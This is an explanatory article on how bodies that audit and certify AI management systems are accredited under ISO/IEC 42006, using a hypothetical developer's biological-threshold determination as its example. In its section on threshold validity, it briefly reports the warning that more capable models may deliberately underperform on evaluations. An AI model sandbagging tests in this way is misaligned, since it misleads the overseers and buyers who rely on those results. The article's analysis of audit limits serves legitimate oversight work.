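# Accreditation and certification of bodies that audit or evaluate AI systems

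## Audits, certificates and accreditation explained

Accreditation and certification are formal ways to establish that an organization, product or person meets published requirements, and that whoever checked was competent to do so. Industries from food to gas fitting rely on them, and they now extend to artificial intelligence. In July 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42006. According to ISO's summary (ISO, 2025), the standard sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify the systems companies use to manage their AI. Legislators and researchers have also proposed other ways to supervise the outside bodies that test the most capable models.

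Suppose a developer announces a new model and says it falls below the company's threshold for dangerous biological capability, the level at which it has promised stronger safeguards. A hospital group that wants to buy access asks who checked this. The developer replies that an outside firm audited the company and that the company holds a certificate. The hospital group then asks who vouches for the firm.

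A buyer has good reason to ask, because it can see very little from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessment of AI relies on public information and publicly accessible products. A developer that opens its records to an assessor usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. So the hospital group cannot tell from the announcement how the evaluators ran their tests or whether anyone softened a bad result, and it probably doesn't employ people who could repeat the tests.

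### What the terms mean

The strictest definitions come from ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary that ISO (2020) issued jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its general term is conformity assessment, the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object of conformity assessment is whatever those requirements apply to, which can be almost anything, including a product, a management system, a set of data, a claim or a person.

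The vocabulary also classifies checks by who performs them. A developer's test of its own model is a first-party check. A check by the hospital group, as a prospective user, would be second-party. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. An outside consultant paid to act for the developer and under its control is still doing first-party work.

AI developers mostly use **evaluation** to mean a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. ISO's nearest term is "testing", which means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, to include analysis of the organization behind the model.

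In an **audit**, the auditor gathers relevant information about something and judges objectively how far it meets specified requirements. ISO notes that these requirements must exist before the audit begins. Brundage and colleagues propose a frontier AI audit that would check a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and check whether the developer's safety and security claims are true. Both checks depend on deep access to non-public information.

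**Certification** is a separate step that follows the checking. A third party reviews the findings, decides that the object meets the requirements and issues a statement saying so. The statement conveys assurance, but according to ISO it does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

**Accreditation** is the same kind of statement, but about the checker. It means that a body has shown its competence, impartiality and consistent operation in specific conformity assessment activities. A firm accredited to certify quality management is therefore not accredited to certify AI management until an accreditation body extends its scope. The definition in British law, reproduced in the Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023), also refers to "a specific conformity assessment activity".

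**Licensing** is government permission or recognition that a body needs to do certain work or to give its work a particular legal effect. It can overlap with accreditation, because a government may make accreditation a condition of a licence. While ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, quoted the accountants' institute AICPA in support of "professional licensure" for AI auditors, together with quality control and peer review. The agency also warned that credentials could severely restrict the already small supply of evaluators if they became too stringent or too few bodies controlled them.

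All of these can apply to the hospital group's one model. An evaluator gives the model several hundred problems in laboratory troubleshooting and reports the score. The other bodies can do their work without using the model. An auditor reads the developer's safety framework and checks whether staff ran the tests it requires. A certification body audits the company's management system and issues a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. An accreditation body examines that certifier and declares it competent to issue such certificates. A government might also require a licence to sell pre-release evaluations.

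### The chain from developer to peer evaluators

The existing system runs upward in four links:

AI developer → certification body → national accreditation body → peer evaluators from other accreditation bodies

At the lowest level, the developer makes statements about itself. ISO calls a first-party attestation a "declaration", and the announcement about the threshold is one.

The certification body attests that the developer's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope. An AI management system consists of the policies, objectives and processes by which an organization governs the AI it provides, develops or uses.

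One level up, the national accreditation body attests that the certification body is competent and impartial for that type of certificate. For AI it applies ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, and the additional AI requirements of ISO/IEC 42006. Britain's accreditation body is UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Germany's is DAkkS, India's is NABCB, and ANAB is a prominent one in the United States. In British policy, accreditation is "the topmost level of control", and the Department for Business and Trade treats it as a public-authority activity that a single not-for-profit body must carry out free from commercial pressure. The international definition is looser. Under ISO/IEC 17000 an accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts or market acceptance, so the hospital group can learn little from the word "accredited"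 on a certificate until it knows which body granted the accreditation.

Peer evaluation addresses that problem. Representatives of other accreditation bodies assess the national body against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and those that pass can join an arrangement under which members recognize one another's accreditations. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran such an arrangement for certification, and its counterpart ILAC ran one for laboratories and inspection. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), a single society registered in New Zealand replaced both federations on 1 January 2026, while six regional groups continue to support the peer evaluations. The Asia-Pacific group's procedures provide for approved lead evaluators and a panel to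 review evaluation reports (APAC, 2026). According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the old marks are expected to stay on certificates until at least 1 January 2029.

Recognition at this level is also granted separately for each scope. UKAS gained recognition for management-system certification in January 1998 and for the certification of persons in October 2016, according to IAF's register.

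Accreditation bodies vouch for one another, so no single authority sits at the top of the chain, though in Britain government appointment is a second source of authority. Each body in the chain attests to something different. The certifier may read the records of the developer's threshold decision, but its statement is about a management system. The accreditation body, which may watch the certifier at work, makes a statement about the certifier, so neither body has issued a statement about the model.

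### A standard for each kind of body

ISO's standards in this area fall into two families that look alike. ANSI's *ISO Management System Standards vs. Conformity Assessment Standards (Part 1)* explains that management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality, apply to any organization that wants to pursue goals in some domain. ISO/IEC 42001 is one of these. The 17000 series applies to bodies that assess others. The table follows the list UKAS uses to grant accreditation, and most of its examples come from UKAS's *Standardised Accreditation Scope Terms* (2026).

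| Standard | Body it governs | Object that the body assesses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | A certifier, laboratory or other assessor | UKAS assessing a certification body |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | An organization's management system | Energy management |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A product, process or service | Transport and storage services |
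| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A sample or an instrument | Food testing |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An item, installation or process | An asbestos survey of a building |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | A person's competence | Gas fitters |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | A claim | Reported greenhouse gas emissions |

The third column matters most for AI, as a comparison with greenhouse gas reporting shows. A manufacturer can hold a certificate for its environmental management system and also pay a verifier to confirm its reported emissions tonnage. These are separate services under separate standards, and a certifier could find the management system in good order in a year when the reported tonnage was wrong. The developer's certificate is like the manufacturer's environmental certificate, while the statement that the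 model is below the threshold is like the reported tonnage.

Laboratory accreditation comes closest to assuring that a particular result is sound. ISO's *Delivering supply chain confidence* states that ISO/IEC 17025 is meant to let laboratories show that they are competent, impartial and "consistently able to produce valid and reliable results". But this assurance covers the laboratory's ability to run a given test properly, not whether the test was the right one for the buyer's question.

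The series is also changing. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* reports new editions of ISO/IEC 17020 and ISO/IEC 17024 in spring 2026. The new ISO/IEC 17020 cuts the categories of independence for inspection bodies from three to two, and the new ISO/IEC 17024 adds requirements on the use of AI in certifying people. A replacement for the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 has reached final draft, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, is taking public comments on it until 28 October.

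### Capability thresholds and threshold determinations

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own framework, or a law, requires further safeguards. A biological threshold might be that the model can give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in producing a known biological weapon. Other thresholds concern cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Observing the dangerous activity directly would pose an unacceptable risk, so developers choose tasks that stand in for it, decide what score would cause concern, run the model on the tasks and interpret the results.

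The threshold determination is the decision at the end of this process. It has three possible outcomes: the model has reached the threshold, it has not, or the developer cannot rule out that it has. The third outcome means the evidence is inconclusive, and the developer may respond by adding safeguards as a precaution. Wrongly determining that the model is below the threshold carries the most risk, because it lets the developer go ahead without the extra safeguards.

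Suppose the developer in the example kept a complete file, with a test plan, dated logs, a score of 52% on a set of multiple-choice virology questions against an alarm level of 60%, a memorandum interpreting the score, and the signature of the responsible executive. An auditor can confirm every item, but the determination may still be unsound. Such questions may be a poor measure of whether the model can help a novice whose experiment keeps failing. The testers may have left the model's refusals switched on, so that the graders counted each refusal as an inability to answer. The company may have tested the model alone and then released it with web search and software tools. The 60% alarm level may also be arbitrary.

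A determination is documented when the file shows who decided what, when and on which results. It is valid when the evidence supports its conclusion about the capability that the threshold describes, for the model and conditions the conclusion covers. The validity argument is the chain of reasons and evidence that links the test results to the conclusion. A valid determination can be poorly documented, and it can still prove wrong, since the evidence may look different a few months later. The duties that Brundage and colleagues assign to auditors include protecting the "construct and ecological validity" of evaluations, which means, roughly, that a test should measure the ability it claims to measure and that the result should hold outside the test setting. They also warn that more capable models may deliberately underperform, and that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days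 or weeks as a system changes.

In conformity assessment, "validation" and "verification" are easy to misread because they refer to checks on claims, not to the validity of a test. According to ISO's (2019) summary of ISO/IEC 17029, validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim is truthfully stated.

The requirement an auditor applies strongly affects what the audit can establish about a determination. A company can meet a requirement to keep records of its evaluations by having a complete file. If the company must instead justify each test as a measure of the capability in question, the auditor needs to know enough about biology and language models to judge the justification.

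### The main positions

One position is to use the existing certification chain. This fits the British policy principle that regulation should rely as far as possible on the infrastructure that already serves voluntary conformity assessment, which is the Department for Business and Trade's preferred source of checks. Advocates of licensing want governments to authorize private bodies, often called independent verification organizations, to check AI developers against set standards or outcomes. Brundage and colleagues favour a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Others would leave the work to public evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose testing before release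 has already found problems that developers then fixed. Supporters of compulsory insurance want insurers, who pay when things go wrong, to demand credible audits before covering a developer.

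## What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of bodies that certify AI management systems

Whether the existing certification chain can serve AI depends partly on what certifiers must know and do before they issue a certificate. To certify conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, they must apply ISO/IEC 42006 together with the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

### Why certifiers have a separate AI standard

Certifiers gained a new service to sell when ISO/IEC 42001 came out in 2023. BSI, Britain's national standards body, says in its catalogue entry *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) that "a new certification market" needs specific competence criteria for the people who work in it. ISO argues that AI brings its own difficulties with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency, so auditors need specialised knowledge and clear rules for their assessments.

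Common rules are also supposed to make certificates comparable. Without them, one firm could send a data scientist and two colleagues for a week while another sent a quality-management auditor for a day, and both could issue certificates naming the same standard. In the scope text of an earlier draft, ISO claimed that the document "ensures the comparability and reproducibility of certificates". In the published edition, ISO (2025) claims only that the requirements "support the demonstration of competence, consistency and reliability". The weaker claim is easier to defend because the standard leaves a good deal to each certifier's judgement.

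ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission drafted ISO/IEC 42006 through the artificial intelligence subcommittee (SC 42) of their joint technical committee for information technology. The final-draft vote ran from 19 February to 16 April 2025, according to ISO (2025), and the first edition was published in July. Other standards bodies are now adopting the text. It became a Japanese standard on 20 August 2026, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *JIS Q 42006* (2026), and DIN (2026) published a draft European version on 24 July.

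ISO/IEC 42006 follows the clause numbering of ISO/IEC 17021-1. Where AI needs no special rule, as with the certifier's organizational structure or personnel records, the clause applies the ISO/IEC 17021-1 rule unchanged. Other clauses add to the general rule or tighten it. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* prints both sets of requirements together in a form that Indian certifiers fill in to show which of their procedures meets each one.

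### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of the client

A client seeking certification must first have an AI management system in operation. NSAI, the Irish standards authority, which also certifies companies, tells applicants to set up a governance structure with defined responsibilities and to write policies on matters such as risk appetite, human oversight and escalation. They must assess the risks and impacts of their AI throughout its life cycle, control the quality and security of data, and control how they develop, test, deploy and change their systems. They must also monitor performance and incidents and keep improving. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine domains, according to the audit firm Schellman. The client's statement of applicability records which controls it applies or excludes, and why. The client must also determine whether it is a producer, provider or customer of the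 AI in question. It then conducts an internal audit and has its management review the results, and the outside auditors later examine the audit and the review.

### Impartiality and insurance

The general standard bars certifiers from offering management-system consultancy to anyone and from carrying out internal audits for the clients they certify. According to NABCB, ISO/IEC 42006 applies this to AI by barring certifiers from consulting for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems related to AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Acting as a client's external data protection officer counts as consulting. ISO/IEC 42006 probably names these four fields because an AI management system draws on all of them, so a certifier that had written a client's risk procedure would later be auditing its own work.

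To prevent certifiers from getting around the rule, the standard also bars them from giving company-specific advice, recommending particular solutions for an AI system, or doing preliminary work that would justify a shorter certification audit. They may not perform an internal audit and call it an "inspection" or an "assessment". They may teach public courses if they give only generic, publicly available information, and they may visit a client before the audit to settle the scope and check that the client is ready. During an audit, they may point out an opportunity for improvement but not recommend how to act on it. Staff who have advised a client normally have to wait two years before auditing it.

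These rules would bar a firm from certifying a frontier AI developer if it had advised that developer on which biological tests to use or what score should cause alarm. It is less clear whether they would bar a firm that only ran the tests. The bar would probably apply if the firm's report ended with recommendations, but a bare table of scores might be acceptable. The firms that know most about dangerous-capability testing are likely to have worked for the few companies that need it, so a strict reading could leave certifiers with few experienced people to draw on.

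The developer still chooses and pays its certifier, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats as a risk for the certifier to manage. According to NABCB, the certifier must identify threats to its impartiality, including financial and contractual ones, and consult a balanced group of interested parties about them. It must also show that its sources of income do not compromise its judgement. But neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 caps the share of a certifier's income that may come from one client.

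On insurance, the general standard requires only "adequate arrangements", while ISO/IEC 42006 requires a policy or an equivalent mechanism that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss in proportion to the client's turnover. A certifier that takes on a developer with revenue of $10 billion therefore needs far more cover than one that audits a $10 million software firm, even if both clients have fifty people working on AI. The standard gives no ratio, so the certifier has to determine the appropriate cover from the characteristics of the client and its AI systems. A note limits the cover to damage from breaches of organizational obligations that result from non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification, and expressly excludes product liability. People harmed by a model therefore could not rely on the certifier's policy to compensate them.

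### Who may audit

According to NABCB, each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full management-system audits, within the past five years and under a more experienced auditor;
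- up-to-date knowledge of AI systems and auditing.

The auditing experience can come from audits against other standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality or ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A data protection specialist who had spent a year reviewing a bank's fraud-detection model could therefore meet the experience requirements after a three-day course and ten supervised days on information-security audits. This threshold is reasonable for much of the market, which includes retailers and hospitals that only use AI.

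The standard separates what every auditor must know from what the audit team must know only as a group. ISO explains that a single person may not have all the necessary skills.

| Subject | Every auditor | The team between them |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | General concepts, terminology and life-cycle processes | Methods and tools of data science and machine learning, including algorithms |
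| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standard and the other documents used in certification | All the controls in its Annex A and how clients implement them |
| Risk | Risks typical of the client's sector | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and, where relevant, information security |
| The client's work | Sector practices, business requirements and AI management tools | Software development, and codes of practice on trustworthy AI in the industry |
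| Technical side of the activity under audit | Not required of each auditor | Required |
| Incidents | Not required of each auditor | Tracing signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system responsible |

The team must also know the legal obligations that apply to AI, although under the general standard a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit.

The knowledge requirements also apply to people who never visit the client. Those who review audit reports or handle appeals need broadly the same knowledge as the auditors. The person who makes the final certification decision can know less, provided that a different employee has reviewed the report.

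The standard also requires less of the person who reviews the client's application, decides what expertise the team needs, picks its members and sets the length of the audit. The table of functions in JSA's *JIS Q42006*, a Japanese draft identical in content to the international standard, requires auditors and report reviewers, but not this person, to know the client's products, processes and organization. This person must know general AI concepts and the typical technologies and risks of the client's sector. Someone with that knowledge can tell that the team needs medical expertise to audit a hospital's diagnostic tool, but may not realize that it needs a member who understands virology experiments to audit a language-model developer.

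An audit team leader must also have taken an active part in all stages of at least three management-system audits, supervised by an AI auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Hardly anyone in a new market could meet this condition, and nobody could gain the experience without a supervisor. For a transition period, the standard therefore accepts three information-security audits under ISO/IEC 27001 in place of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. In JSA's wording, this period lasts at most two years from the year after publication in 2025, so it should end with 2027. Until then, the person leading an audit of an AI developer may have trained only on information-security audits.

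### Outsourcing and withheld material

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets conditions for outsourcing, but ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The ban makes it easier to tell who is responsible for an audit, because a certifier cannot sell one under its own name and then pass the work to an unaccredited firm.

Certifiers can still use outside specialists. According to a note in the general standard, which NABCB reproduces, hiring an individual employee of another organization as an auditor or technical expert "does not constitute outsourcing". A certifier could therefore contract with an individual biosecurity researcher from a testing laboratory, but it could not outsource part of the audit to the laboratory. The researcher would have to accept the certifier's rules on confidentiality and impartiality and disclose any relationship with the client.

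Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client to report any relevant information it cannot share because it is confidential or sensitive, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If not, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. The certifier and client must also agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information.

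So an auditor has no automatic right to see source code, but a client can't withhold whatever it likes and still expect a certificate. How much it can withhold depends on what "adequately" means. Suppose the developer from the earlier example refuses to show transcripts of its biological tests because they contain hazardous instructions. One certifier might accept summary scores and the signed approval form, reasoning that it is auditing a process. Another might insist on reading some transcripts in a secure room. Both could defend their decision under this clause, but the first would find it easier to keep the client.

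A buyer would struggle to find out which of these had happened. According to NABCB, a certifier must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, which standard and scope it covers, and where the client is located. Most other information stays confidential unless the client publishes it. Neither standard lists withheld material among the things a certificate must state.

### One audit from scope to renewal

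The developer first proposes a scope, such as "development and provision of general-purpose language models". *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025), from the certifier ISOQAR, advises clients to state their role, the activities covered and their boundaries, and to refer to the statement of applicability. Under ISO/IEC 42006, that statement "defines the scope of certification". The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the developer rents computing power from a cloud company, its risk assessment must address that dependency, even though the certificate does not cover the cloud company.

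Once the certifier has accepted the application, it names the audit team, and the developer may object to individual members. The certifier can do part of the work remotely if it has analysed the risks of doing so, and it can combine the audit with one for another standard, such as one on information security.

Stage 1 deals mainly with the design of the management system. The auditors collect the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and work out how the system fits the company, its risks and its AI policy. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certifier, describes a discussion with top management, an evaluation of how the client handles risk, and checks on its choice of controls. The auditors put the results in a written report. Before stage 2, the certifier reviews this report and confirms that the next team has the necessary competence, which gives it a second chance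 to notice that it needs a specialist. The developer may also need time to fix any weaknesses the auditors found.

In stage 2 the auditors check whether people follow the system in practice. They interview staff, watch them work and read records, sampling because they cannot examine everything. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that they must confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". Suppose the developer's policy requires the head of safety to sign every threshold determination before release. The auditors might pick three of the past year's ten releases and compare the signature and release dates. If one model went on sale two days before the signature, they would record a nonconformity. They would have to cite the requirement and the evidence, but they could not suggest a cause or a remedy.

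According to NABCB, the audit's objectives include determining whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls its risks call for, and whether it has achieved the objectives it set for the system. An auditor could therefore object to a process that plainly didn't work, even if all its paperwork was in order. How far the auditor could also object to the science behind a test depends on the client's own objectives and on what the auditor is able to recognize.

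People who did not carry out the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. If the audit found a major nonconformity, the certifier must first verify that the client has corrected it. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the client's plan to correct it. The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and includes a warning that it does not authorize product labels. A buyer who wants to know which controls the developer excluded has to ask the developer for the statement itself.

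A certificate normally lasts three years. The first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months of the certification decision, followed by at least one per calendar year until the year of renewal. Each surveillance audit covers internal audits, management reviews, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes, but it need not cover the whole system. For AI management systems, the certifier must also adapt its surveillance programme to issues with the client's AI systems and justify the adapted programme, and its report must record significant changes since the last audit.

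Between visits, the client must by contract report without delay anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples such as new owners, the departure of key staff and major changes to processes. The release of a new product isn't among them, because the general standard predates this problem and applies to every industry. A developer audited each January could release models in March and September under an unchanged process, and the certifier might not examine the decisions behind them until the following January. The certifier can make short-notice or unannounced visits in response to complaints or changes, but only if it hears about them.

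In the third year, the certifier audits the whole system again and reviews its performance over the cycle. If the client or its circumstances have changed significantly, the certifier may also have to repeat stage 1. The certifier must suspend a certificate when the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses the scheduled audits. If the client does not fix the problem in the time allowed, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

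### How long the auditors stay

Audit time strongly affects the price of a certificate and how closely auditors can examine the management system. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for calculating it, and Annex B gives examples. A certifier can divide the days among its team as it likes, but it may not reduce the calculated total.

NSAI explains that it sets a base audit time from the number of people involved in the client's AI life cycle, then applies percentage adjustments for factors such as regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive or high-risk uses and reliance on third parties. The accounting firm Sensiba has published base figures that it attributes to the standard, some of which appear here in auditor days.

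| People in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

Say the example developer has 90 people working on AI full time. It also uses 20 contractors at half time, who count as 10, and 40 lawyers and IT staff who each spend a quarter of their time supporting the system and so count as another 10. The total is 110 full-time equivalents. The company both produces a model and provides it to customers, so it has several roles, and its base time is 16 days. If the adjustments for complexity and high-risk use came to 25%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the initial audit would take:

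16 × 1.25 = 20 auditor days

A surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. For the developer, that is about 6.7 days a year, and a little over 33 days for the initial audit and two surveillance audits together. Sensiba notes that organizations can also base the estimate on the single role with the higher value. If the developer counted only as a producer, the same calculation would give 15 days for the initial audit instead of about 20.

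Twenty auditor days is one working week for a team of four. Divided evenly among the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, it comes to about half a day each, and the team also has to cover the main clauses, discuss its findings and write the report. That may be enough time to confirm that the developer has a procedure for threshold decisions and to follow two or three decisions through it, but the team would struggle to also do a fresh analysis of several hundred test transcripts.

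Headcount is a sensible measure of how many processes there are to check, which is the reason Sensiba gives for using it, but it doesn't measure well how dangerous a product could be. Among producers in the table, one with 150 staff gets less than three times as much audit time as one with ten, and a small team with an exceptionally capable model would start with a short audit. The adjustments for high-risk use can partly compensate for this.

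The two standards also appear to differ on whether an outside expert's days count towards total audit time. As NABCB reproduces them, ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes time spent by team members who are not auditors, while ISO/IEC 42006 describes the times in Annex A as relating to the audit team and "potential technical experts on site". If an expert's days do count, a certifier that brings in a virologist for two days has two fewer days for its auditors, which would give a certifier with a tight budget a reason not to bring one.

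### Whether the competence rules suit frontier developers

The AI-specific requirements that NABCB reproduces from clauses 5 to 9 do not mention dangerous-capability testing, biological or cyber thresholds, or how to draw out a model's full abilities before measuring them. The remaining clause, on the certifier's own management system, applies ISO/IEC 17021-1. Judging by their titles, the three annexes cover audit time, worked examples of it, and a template for certificates.

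An auditor could therefore satisfy every numbered item on experience and training and still miss the previously described faults in the example developer's determination. Knowing about bias, data quality and software development would not be enough for the auditor to notice, for instance, that the model's refusals had lowered its score.

Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that the listed knowledge is only a minimum. The certifier must also define the knowledge and skills its team needs for the client's organization and "technical area", which covers both the field of AI and how the client uses it. If the scope includes a frontier model and the tests that control its release, the criteria ought to include an understanding of such tests. The certifier must have access to the necessary expertise and can add technical experts to the team. If it lacks the competence, it can decline the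 application. The standard also applies equally to a supermarket's demand forecasts, so it would be odd for it to list the skills needed for pathogen research.

This shows that a certifier can assemble a suitable team under ISO/IEC 42006. It is less clear that it must, because it writes the criteria itself. The standard's examples of technical areas are broad, such as natural language processing, image recognition, fraud detection and healthcare. One certifier might put a frontier developer under "natural language processing" and send auditors who know chatbots, while another might require experience of biological or cyber evaluations. Both would have defined criteria and followed them, and their certificates would look alike. The common rules were meant to prevent such differences between certifiers.

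Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a technical expert may advise the audit team but may not act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany the expert throughout. A specialist who thought the developer's virology questions measured the wrong thing could explain why, but the auditors would have to decide whether this was a nonconformity. They may be reluctant to record one on a point they do not fully understand and the client's scientists dispute.

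If a more specific standard or certification scheme built on ISO/IEC 42001 sets additional competence criteria, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to apply them, and the audit criteria can include controls beyond those in Annex A. A scheme for frontier developers could, for example, require every audit team to include someone who has designed dangerous-capability tests, and require auditors to read a minimum sample of transcripts. Without such a scheme, who is on the team depends on the certifier's own criteria and on whether an accreditation body accepts them.

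## How national accreditation bodies supervise certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 lets certifiers write their own criteria for audit teams, so the accreditation body's decision to accept or reject those criteria is important. The accreditation body's assessors are often the only outsiders who read a certifier's files and watch its auditors at work.

### A certifier applies in India

A certifier in Pune that already audits information security and wants to issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates might apply to NABCB, part of the national quality council that the Indian government and industry set up together. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) requires it to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO/IEC 42006 and five IAF documents intended to keep accreditation uniform across countries. The IAF documents cover clients with several sites, the transfer of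 certificates between certifiers, remote audits, combined audits and the entry of certificates in an international database.

ISO/IEC 17011 sets the main steps, so they are much the same in other countries. NABCB must first make sure it has assessors competent in the new field. It then reviews the certifier's documents, using the checklist that matches the certifier's procedures to each clause of the two standards. Its assessors mark each entry as compliant or not and add comments, and the form has room for two rounds of replies.

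This is the first chance to catch weak competence criteria. An assessor who knew something about dangerous-capability tests could object if the Pune firm required only experience with chatbots. Nothing on the form covers this point, so it is up to the assessor to raise it.

At the office assessment, the team checks whether the certifier follows its own procedures. NABCB requires certifiers to have procedures for qualifying and monitoring all certification staff, and for calculating the length of each kind of audit. An assessor might check one auditor's file for the required four years of work experience and 24 hours of training, then recalculate the audit time for two clients.

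The assessors also go with the certifier's auditors to a client, such as a bank that uses a fraud-detection model, and watch them work. Accreditation bodies call this witnessing. The assessors check whether the auditors ask for evidence, notice incomplete answers and classify their findings correctly, but they don't audit the client themselves.

In quality management, a certifier's accreditation lists the economic sectors it covers. NABCB has decided not to specify sectors for AI management systems, so a certifier that NABCB had watched only at a bank could certify a frontier developer under the same accreditation. The certifier itself first judges whether it is competent to certify that client, and NABCB may not review that judgement until a later visit.

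People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation. Supervision then continues in a cycle, which under ANAB's rules lasts at most five years and includes further office and witness assessments. ISO/IEC 17011 allows no more than two years between assessments. Assessors read only a sample of files, so most go unread. If the Pune firm had 60 AI clients and the assessors picked six files at random on each visit, they would have a one in ten chance of picking the frontier developer's file each time. They could instead choose that file deliberately because of the risk, which would be a better use of their time.

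If a certifier fails to correct a serious problem, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation, narrow the scope or withdraw it. ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* lists withdrawals and both current and past suspensions, so buyers can look up a certifier's record. Losing accreditation would damage the certifier's business and force its clients, even those whose audits were sound, to find a replacement. Accreditation bodies therefore have reason to threaten to withdraw accreditation more often than they actually do so.

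### How ANAB, UKAS and DAkkS approach AI

ANAB publishes the name of each applicant and promises to respond to comments that arrive within 30 days of the application. In late September 2026 it listed four applicants for ISO/IEC 42001, one in Taiwan and three in the United States. One of the U.S. applications dated from March 2025, so an application can stay open for a year and a half.

UKAS began with a pilot that had received eight applications by the time of its *Pilot accreditation update*. It processed them while still developing competence criteria for its own assessors and working out how to divide the field into scopes. By autumn 2025, UKAS had hired specialists on contract and set up a technical committee to define "what good looks like" in AI certification. It was witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to completing the process,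 with 12 more behind them. UKAS then announced its first accreditation, of BSI. The pilot is now over, and UKAS's ordinary operations team handles applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

DAkkS has put much of its public effort into writing standards. It helped draft ISO/IEC 42006 and now has a central role in developing ISO/IEC 42007, which will guide people who design certification schemes for AI systems themselves. It expects ISO/IEC 42007 to be published in late 2027.

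All of these bodies had to decide what to do while ISO/IEC 42006 was unfinished. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, against the draft and began moving it to the final text after publication, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). New applicants must meet the final text from the start.

When a standard for certifiers changes, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) usually sets the deadlines. For ISO/IEC 27006-1, which covers information-security certifiers, IAF (2024) required accreditation bodies to be ready by 31 December 2024, to start using the new edition for all initial assessments by 31 March 2025, and to move every certifier to it by 31 March 2026.

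The arrangements for AI are less clear. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* and UKAS's programme description both list the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements, but neither gives a deadline for certifiers accredited earlier. DAkkS's account of its AI work gives no date either. NABCB lists a transition policy among its notices. Its accreditation criteria of January 2026 still allow use of the draft "till the publication of final version", although ISO had published that version six months before. The January revision changed only NABCB's office address. This probably does little harm, since NABCB's checklist already uses the final text, but a buyer can't tell from a certifier's accreditation which edition the assessors used.

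### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation bodies must follow many of the rules they enforce on certifiers. They may not sell certification or consultancy, must use competent assessors, and must keep assessment separate from the final decision. They also need procedures for complaints and appeals.

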